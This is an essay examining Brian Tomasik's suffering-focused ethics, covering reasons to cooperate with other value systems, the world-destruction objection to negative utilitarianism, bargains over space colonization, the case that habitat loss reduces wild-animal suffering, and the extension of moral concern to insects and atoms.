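Tomasik gives his reasons for cooperation in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014). A value system is a set of moral goals, which may conflict with other people's. His rule is to help other value systems when we can do a lot for them with little sacrifice, and to give up small gains that would seriously harm them. He thinks we should follow it even if we don't care about their goals.

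His example is two clubs with booths at a university fair. One promotes Emacs and the other Vi, rival text-editing programs, and each club thinks the other's program is harmful. An hour spent organising the fair brings each club 10 signups. An hour spent on a club's own booth brings it 15 signups and the other club none. Each club scores a point for every signup of its own and loses half a point for every signup of its rival's. Organising is therefore worth 10 − 5 = 5 points to the club that does it, compared with 15 for working on its booth. The table gives the scores, with Emacs first.

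| | Vi helps organise | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| Emacs helps organise | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| Emacs works on its booth | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each club gains 10 points by working on its own booth, whatever the other club does. But if both do so, each gets 7.5 points instead of the 10 it would get if both helped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting (here, refusing to help), although both would do better if both cooperated.

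Tomasik answers that most of life has more than one round. If there is another fair next year, the other club will remember. He doesn't calculate how likely the next fair must be, but it follows from his numbers. Suppose that after one refusal, the other club never helps again. A club that refuses gains 10 points now and loses 10 − 7.5 = 2.5 points at every later fair, so it breaks even if it can expect four more fairs. If the chance of another fair is always p, the expected number is p/(1 − p), which equals 4 when p is 0.8. A club therefore does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another fair is at least 80%.

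The clubs' hostility makes this figure high. If neither minded the other's signups, a refusal would gain 5 points now and lose 5 at each later fair, and a 50% chance would be enough. If each club lost a full point for every signup its rival got, both would score zero whether they both helped or both refused, so cooperating would gain them nothing. People who strongly oppose each other's goals therefore need to find something that one side wants a lot and the other loses little by giving up.

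*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) gives an example of such a bargain. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering in them. If each side has a 50% chance of complete control, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, then fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists may care most about large animals and the variety of species. The welfarists could then remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists would miss least, and this compromise might guarantee each side a value of 60.

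The terms of a bargain depend on each side's power. In a version where the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, a standard bargaining formula gives them about 88 and the welfarists about 34. Both do better than the 80 and 20 they could expect from fighting. Tomasik dislikes that "might makes right" in such bargains but sees no way to avoid it.

He has other reasons for being nice: people feel grateful to those who help them, a good reputation is useful, and each act of cooperation supports a norm that benefits everyone. He also thinks we might one day come to share other people's values. Vinding (2020) adds in *Why altruists should be cooperative* that hostility puts off potential supporters and can make altruists' values a target for revenge.

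Tomasik opposes cheating in secret, even though most of these benefits depend on other people seeing what we do. One slip could ruin a reputation, and deception can show in ways we don't notice. He thinks it is best to become someone who really wants to help, though he admits that this may take "a little bit of faith". If others keep defecting, he thinks we should stop helping them until they cooperate again, so that we aren't exploited.

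### When there is no next round

If someone destroyed the world, nobody would be left to retaliate or to think badly of the person responsible. In the Emacs and Vi calculation, the chance of another round would be zero, so defecting would be the better strategy. The case against destroying the world therefore has to rest on Tomasik's other reasons.

One argument against trying to destroy the world is that a failed attempt would give survivors good reason to hate anyone who shared the culprit's views. Tomasik warns that suffering reducers must not become "a despised group", and compares this to how Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo. The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* argues that even trying to destroy the world would provoke so much hostility that cooperation would become impossible. It also warns against irreversible decisions in general, since we may be wrong about the facts or about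 our own goals.

Another reason to cooperate would apply even if success were certain. In a section of *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems*, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld suggests that a very large universe probably contains others who reason as we do but have different values. If we respect other people's values, that is evidence that these others do too. Knutsson applies this to killing everyone, which would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing things we would hate. The argument doesn't depend on future interactions on Earth, but it does depend on a contested theory of rational choice and on a great many distant people thinking like us.

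The remaining option is firm rules. Tomasik treats "don't trash other value systems" as a weak ethical injunction, a rule we follow because calculating case by case tends to give worse results. He says it is weaker than the injunctions against lying and stealing, and that it lapses when others harm our values without remorse. A suffering reducer could easily decide that the rest of humanity was doing this, so ruling out mass killing requires a stronger, unconditional injunction.

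Tomasik's examples of stronger injunctions are those against "lying, stealing, and so on", which presumably include one against killing, though he doesn't say so there. Elsewhere he has urged people who share his fears about the future to remain peaceful. He also tells antinatalists, as a point about tactics, that pushing for the elimination of the human race "is not going to work" among people who love life and want to protect their children.

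Knutsson gives three reasons why such rules don't fully answer the world destruction argument. The theory would still count the act as right if it had the best results, even if a well-trained conscience would prevent it. The best rules may also differ between people, in which case someone with unusual power should be prepared to make an exception. And if we should ever calculate the consequences of an act, we should surely do so when the stakes are this high. Knutsson is discussing utilitarians of every kind, but all three points apply to Tomasik.

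A critic who thinks killing is wrong in itself will therefore remain unsatisfied. Tomasik can give fairly strong reasons why a negative utilitarian should never try to destroy the world: the chance of failure is high, and the effects of success are unclear. Without those reasons, his only objections would be that people would lose some happiness and what they want for themselves, and he thinks extreme suffering matters more. Ord can't press this point very far, because his utilitarianism also makes the wrongness of killing depend on its results.

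Vinding mentions that someone could concede more to the critic by accepting a moral rule against killing while still believing that suffering matters more than happiness. This view would forbid destroying the world whatever the consequences, but it would no longer be negative utilitarianism.

The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* warns that people might take up the theory without the arguments for cooperation and naively try to act on it. It recommends promoting negative utilitarianism only in a form that makes the commitment to cooperation clear.

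### Space colonization

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) gives a probability of about 70% that space colonization by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. Even so, he favors cooperation and doesn't want suffering reducers to fight colonization. He thinks that someone will go ahead anyway, that stopping them would take extreme measures, and that those who develop the technology will end up with most of the power.

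He proposes a bargain instead. Suffering reducers would accept colonization, and people who want to colonize space would focus on preventing the suffering it could cause rather than on making it more likely. The colonizers might agree, for example, not to spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations of suffering minds. This would give suffering reducers a good chance of getting part of what they want, instead of a tiny chance of getting all of it. They would also benefit in the other 30% of cases, where colonization reduces suffering.

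To support this, Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which computer programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The most successful programs were never the first to defect, though they did retaliate. He concludes that suffering reducers should make the first offer and temporarily withdraw their help if the colonizers show no concern for suffering.

In 2008, Ord proposed a small version of such a bargain, in which charities on opposite sides of an issue such as gun control would cancel out part of their spending and give the money to a cause both support. Tomasik suggests that suffering reducers and advocates of colonization could do the same. But he knew of no organisation that had arranged such a swap.

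The larger bargain is much harder to secure. Nobody can make promises for everyone who may one day settle space, and Tomasik admits it is often hard to tell whether a large organisation has made a real concession or would have done the same thing anyway. Suffering reducers are also few, and he says the terms of a compromise depend on power. They may have to give up their opposition now in return for safeguards they cannot enforce later.

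## Should there be fewer wild animals, and do very simple beings count?

Tomasik hopes that anyone who settles other planets will leave wild animals behind, because he thinks most wild animals on this one have bad lives. He has also concluded that there should usually be fewer of them on Earth. Tomasik (2016), in *Habitat Loss, Not Preservation, Generally Reduces Wild-Animal Suffering*, was replying to Yew-Kwang Ng, the economist who founded welfare biology, the study of how well wild animals' lives go. Ng had written that concern for animals strengthens the case for conservation. Tomasik thinks it usually does the opposite:

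1. *Most wild animals die young.* In most species a mother has enormous numbers of offspring, and the population can stay stable only if nearly all of them die before they breed. Biologists call these species r-strategists. K-strategists, such as zebras and humans, have few young and look after them.
2. *Most of these lives contain more suffering than happiness.* An animal that starves or meets a predator soon after birth has had little time to enjoy anything.
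3. *We cannot improve such lives on a large scale.* Most of the animals are small mammals, fish and insects, and there are far too many of them to care for.
4. *So it is better if fewer come into existence.* Animals ultimately depend on plants for food, so less plant growth means fewer animals and less suffering.

Destroying a habitat causes severe suffering at first, as when a rainforest burns, but Tomasik thinks the births it prevents over the following decades matter more. He believes humans have on the whole reduced suffering in nature, and cites estimates that vertebrate populations fell by about half over 40 years and invertebrate populations by 45%. This argument also complicates the case for vegetarianism, because livestock graze about 26% of the world's ice-free land. Tomasik sees a strong possibility that meat production, especially of beef, prevents more suffering in the wild than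 it causes on farms. He therefore considers improving conditions for captive animals a safer goal than ending factory farming.

In a later note, Tomasik wished he had written "plant growth" instead of "habitat" in his title. Irrigating a desert for cattle destroys a habitat but feeds more animals, so by his reasoning the desert should stay as it is. In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen adds that r-strategists tend to be adaptable and sometimes become more common when people disturb a habitat. Only destruction that greatly reduces plant growth, such as desertification, reliably reduces their numbers.

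Ng himself opposes destroying nature because he expects humans to be able to help wild animals one day. Tomasik replies that this would take "god-like technology", and that a civilisation with such technology would probably contain so many digital minds that biological life would hardly matter by comparison. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) also disputes the third step, and proposes a precautionary approach to intervening on animals' behalf. But Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering*, report a common worry that even a modest measure such as vaccination helps some animals and harms others. This worry arguably favours Tomasik's cruder remedy, because the effect on animal numbers is easier to predict when plants disappear than when a disease does.

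Sandler and Palmer also describe a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a view must be false because it leads to an absurd conclusion. If wild animals' lives are so bad, nobody can improve them, and their welfare matters more than anything else about nature, then the massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past 50 years looks like a good thing. Tomasik accepts this conclusion, so the argument can persuade only people who value species and ecosystems for their own sake, or who doubt that the animals' lives were bad.

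### Six minutes of dying

The philosopher Michael Plant argues in *The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering* that nobody can know whether wild animals have good lives. He thinks Tomasik dwells on vivid deaths, neglects ordinary days of grazing and mating, and leaves out the pleasure of the lions. He also argues that asking whether we would like to be an insect doesn't help, since someone can dislike the idea of being a rock star without thinking rock stars are miserable.

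Tomasik had quoted an account of lions taking six minutes to kill a zebra. Plant supposes that the zebra has lived for 25 years, or 13,140,000 minutes, and has been happy on the whole. For the death to outweigh the life, each minute of dying must be 2,190,000 times as bad as an average minute of living was good (13,140,000 ÷ 6). Plant finds that hard to believe. Tomasik replied that 25 years is probably close to the maximum lifespan and cited an average of about nine years, which lowers the figure to about 790,000. He agreed that this makes little difference to Plant's argument.

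A shorter life makes a great deal of difference, however. The last row of this table is an invented case.

| Animal | Length of life | Time spent dying | How many times as bad each minute of dying must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra, Plant's figure | 25 years | 6 minutes | 2,190,000 |
| Zebra, Tomasik's figure | 9 years | 6 minutes | About 790,000 |
| Plant's second example | 1.15 years | 1 hour | About 10,000 |
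| Invented insect | 1 week | 10 minutes | About 1,000 |

Most of the animals in Tomasik's argument are more like the insect than the zebra. Even someone who gives suffering no special weight might think a minute of agony is 1,000 times as bad as a minute of feeding is good. But the insect's ten minutes are a guess. *Why we need to resist the idea of net negative lives*, a 2026 forum post, points out that we would need to know when an animal becomes conscious and how long it takes to die, and objects that nobody provides these figures. The onset of consciousness matters because a larva that dies before it can feel anything adds no suffering.

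Tomasik mainly replied to Plant that the balance of happiness and suffering depends on values as well as facts. He finds it "viscerally obvious" that a minute of being eaten alive outweighs millions of minutes of mild happiness, while other people find the opposite obvious, and there is no neutral way to decide. He conceded that many people, perhaps most, would judge a zebra's full 25-year life good overall. He thought it plausible, but unclear, that more than half of fully informed people would find more suffering than happiness in nature as a whole.

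Plant thought this reply undermined the original argument, and asked how Tomasik could say that nature contains more suffering than happiness if there is no fact about how pain compares with pleasure. Tomasik answered that such claims need a footnote saying how the writer defines the two. Plant agreed that once we have a definition, the rest is a question of fact, and suggested starting from people's reports of how they feel. Tomasik then asked what score to give someone under torture who would not accept one second of it for any amount of happiness. That person might report minus infinity. We could set a lower limit, but it would be arbitrary and would largely determine how much suffering counts against happiness.

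Tomasik is right that measurement involves value judgments, but this changes the claim, as Plant points out. The 2016 essay assumes that most wild animals have more bad experiences than good ones. Tomasik replied to Plant that he often means something weaker, that nature contains major sources of suffering which might persuade even someone who doesn't share his values. Plant could accept that and still think nobody has shown whether the bad experiences outweigh the good.

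### The mistake in Ng's proof

In a 1995 paper, Ng argued mathematically that, under reasonable assumptions about evolution, total suffering should exceed total enjoyment. He called this the Buddhist Premise. Tomasik quotes this conclusion in his 2016 essay. In 2019, Ng and the researcher Zach Groff published a correction of an error in the proof. With the error fixed, the same model allows either suffering or enjoyment to be greater.

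This is because suffering drains an animal's biological resources, such as energy, but only when it occurs. If nearly all the young are going to suffer, intense suffering uses a lot of these resources and brings little reproductive benefit, so natural selection should make it milder. Suppose 99 out of 100 young die and one survives. If each death is as bad as the survivor's life is good, suffering exceeds enjoyment by 99 to 1, but if each death is only one two-hundredth as bad, enjoyment is about twice as great. Groff stresses that suffering may still predominate, but he suspects that many people believe it does because they relied, directly or through other authors, on a mistaken result.

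Tomasik congratulated them. He said he had occasionally cited the proof but had always considered it extremely weak evidence because the model was so speculative. He gave the corrected version little weight for the same reason. He would rather watch videos of animals, read about their lives and form a subjective opinion. Groff agreed that such models deserve fairly little weight.

However, Tomasik's own method has a problem that Plant had already raised. People film dramatic deaths but rarely film the fish larvae and newly hatched insects that make up most of the total. Clare Palmer argued in *The Value of Wild Nature* (2021) that it would take much more evidence to show that most wild animals have terrible lives. Without the proof, the case depends on the early deaths and how bad we think they are.

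### Duties to animals that already exist

Even if most wild lives are bad, clearing a forest kills animals that are alive now, and some of them may have good lives. Johannsen thinks most r-strategists have bad lives, but that the few that reach adulthood probably have lives worth living. He argues that killing them to prevent other animals from being born is wrong because the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to help. He doesn't think the duty not to kill is absolute. For example, he once suggested that saving 10 billion people would justify killing one.

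Bob Fischer (2022), in *Two Challenges to Johannsen on Habitat Destruction*, doubts that this protects habitats. Johannsen had suggested that adult wild animals live about as well as people in absolute poverty, or somewhat worse, and Fischer doubts that many such lives are good. Even if they are, he argues, each new generation in a surviving habitat will include young that suffer and die, and their total number will eventually pass any threshold. Future happy animals don't offset this suffering, he argues, because nobody has a duty to bring them into existence.

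Johannsen concedes that the numbers may be large enough, but replies that killing must also be necessary. He would use gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, to make pain hardly bother young r-strategists for the first few weeks of life. They would still feel pain and avoid harm. He argues that preventing lives that contain only mild pain would not justify killing, just as preventing 10 billion headaches would not.

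Scientists have bred mice with a reduced capacity to suffer, but extending this to countless wild species would be much harder, and Tomasik is sceptical about large-scale gene drives. He judges acts by their results, so he treats the suffering of animals killed by habitat loss as a harm that later benefits can outweigh. Johannsen's objection does not cover every way of limiting wild animal numbers. A government that decides against planting a new forest kills no animals, so the duty not to kill gives it no reason to plant one.

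### Why Tomasik doesn't campaign for habitat loss

Tomasik himself is cautious because eroded soil and scarce water, which may reduce plant growth, may also lead to wars, arms races and failures of compromise. He thinks even a small loss of international cooperation could lead to vast numbers of suffering beings in the far future, which might outweigh the gains for wild animals today.

Habitat destruction is also unpopular because people love wild places. Tomasik fears that promoting it too aggressively could turn the public against the idea of helping wild animals, much as violent activists damaged the campaign against animal experiments. He would rather argue against taking wildlife to other planets or simulating it on computers. Few people want those projects yet, and opposing them doesn't require anyone to give up existing wild places.

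### From insects to atoms

Tomasik's case for habitat loss rests mainly on the huge numbers of very small animals. Plant objects that Tomasik starts with a zebra, whose pain is easy to believe in, but ends with animals like fruit flies, where pain is harder to believe in. The animals with the worst lives may be those least able to feel. Tomasik agrees that individual K-strategists are generally more sentient, but thinks r-strategists still matter more in total, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. By one estimate, land invertebrates together weigh more than all vertebrates, and he suspects that their lead in total neurons is even larger. Johannsen adds that even if invertebrates feel nothing, most sentient animals are still r-strategists, because many fish and small mammals are.

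The forum post *Insects Are Not Moderately Important* argues that insects are either the most important thing in the world or of no importance, because so many of them die. Nearly 600 billion die every second. If a painful insect death is one six-millionth as bad as an equally painful experience for a human, these deaths are together as bad as about 100,000 such human experiences a second (the post gives 50,000, which seems to be a slip).

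There is no obvious reason for this kind of multiplication to stop at insects. Tomasik believes in graded sentience, and *My favorite articles by Brian Tomasik and what they are about* lists essays in which he extends it to bacteria, plants and laptops. To take an invented figure, suppose one bacterium matters a millionth of a billionth (10^−15) as much as a person. There are roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth and 10^10 people. Together the bacteria would matter as much as 10^30 × 10^−15 = 10^15 people, or 100,000 times as much as everyone alive.

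Tomasik takes this reasoning to its limit in *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, an essay he describes as sincere but exploratory. The observable universe contains about 10^80 hydrogen atoms, so if each had more than 10^−70 times the sentience of a person, together they would matter more than humanity.

Tomasik gives even atoms some moral weight. He compares a hand that jerks back from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. The reflex is vastly more complex, but at the most abstract level, the hand and the protons both withdraw under a certain condition. He sees no point between the two cases at which a process becomes too simple to count.

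A vague word can still fail to apply to some things, though, and some suffering-focused authors don't follow Tomasik here. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding grants that we cannot rule out suffering in bacteria or physics, but thinks there are reasons to doubt it. In a 2025 discussion of *Caring about Bugs Isn’t Weird*, Fischer said it was reasonable to see important differences between at least some insects and smaller creatures such as nematode worms.

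### Is concern for atoms absurd?

Many readers think Tomasik's theory is refuted by its implication that we should worry about hydrogen. Luke Muehlhauser, who has written a long report on which beings matter morally, described Tomasik's view in 2016 as "pan-everythingism about everything", with consciousness in all matter as just one uninformative special case. Tomasik accepts the description for sufficiently broad concepts, so that if a little consciousness is everywhere, a little life and a little beauty are too.

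Tomasik says he feels a very small amount of sympathy for a water droplet once he sees that, like a person, it is a collection of molecules that responds to its surroundings. He therefore denies that he is merely following an argument to a strange conclusion. This answers critics who say he has reasoned himself out of his own moral feelings, but it doesn't give other people a reason to share those feelings.

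His practical answer is to divide his effort. *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* suggests this split:

- 10% for clearly important suffering, such as that of higher animals
- 25% for insects and other creatures whose sentience is more doubtful
- 40% for digital minds in the far future
- 25% for the most speculative possibilities, including physics

The split keeps atoms from outweighing everything else, but the multiplication doesn't support it. If atoms have the weight he considers, his own assumption of linearity implies that nearly all the effort should go to physics, provided anything can be done there. He doesn't go that far because the conclusion would seem crazy. A critic of habitat loss could use the same reason to limit the share that goes to insects, however many there are.

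Tomasik also gives a reason to distrust the multiplication when we aren't sure that atoms count: the answer depends on the unit we use, and we have no basis for choosing one. If we measure everything in units of human importance, even a small chance that atoms matter makes their total enormous, but if the unit is one atom's importance, the possibility that atoms don't matter makes a person infinitely more important than all of them. He adds that we should never take such wagers at face value, because anyone can invent a tiny chance of something vast. He still takes this one somewhat seriously because it seems to follow from other things he believes.

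Even if atoms did matter morally, it isn't clear how to help them. Particles attract as well as repel, so Tomasik thinks most people would be about as likely to see more happiness than suffering in physics as the reverse. People who cared about physics might then try to create more of it, which he would consider a disaster. He is unsure whether suffering reducers should promote the idea that atoms matter.

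### Is there a fact about who suffers?

Another objection is that, on Tomasik's view of consciousness, claims about what suffers can't be right or wrong. In 2017 Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, a group that looks for a mathematical theory of experience, argued that if suffering is a label, people who disagree about what suffers have no way to settle the disagreement. Tomasik thinks animals suffer a great deal. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also thinks of minds as computations, is confident that they don't suffer. If the theory can't be used to settle whether a dog suffers, Johnson saw little hope of using it for less familiar minds.

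He also described a shaken bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation, the moving pieces carry out the same computation as a brain under torture, though under other interpretations they don't. Tomasik has written that there is no objective answer to which computation a physical system is performing, so it seems he cannot simply say that the popcorn isn't in pain.

Tomasik answers that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. He thinks we choose among definitions of consciousness as we choose among definitions of justice, by looking for one that fits our empathy, our principles against discrimination and what we know about the brain. Johnson replies that people have no reason to converge on an answer unless there is a true one.

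People can use vague words even if no hidden fact settles exactly what they mean, and most would agree about the clear cases. But Tomasik's largest numbers come from the cases where people agree least. Almost any sensible definition of pain covers a zebra being eaten by lions, while only a few very broad ones cover an electron, and anyone who adopts one of those has to count something like 10^80 electrons.
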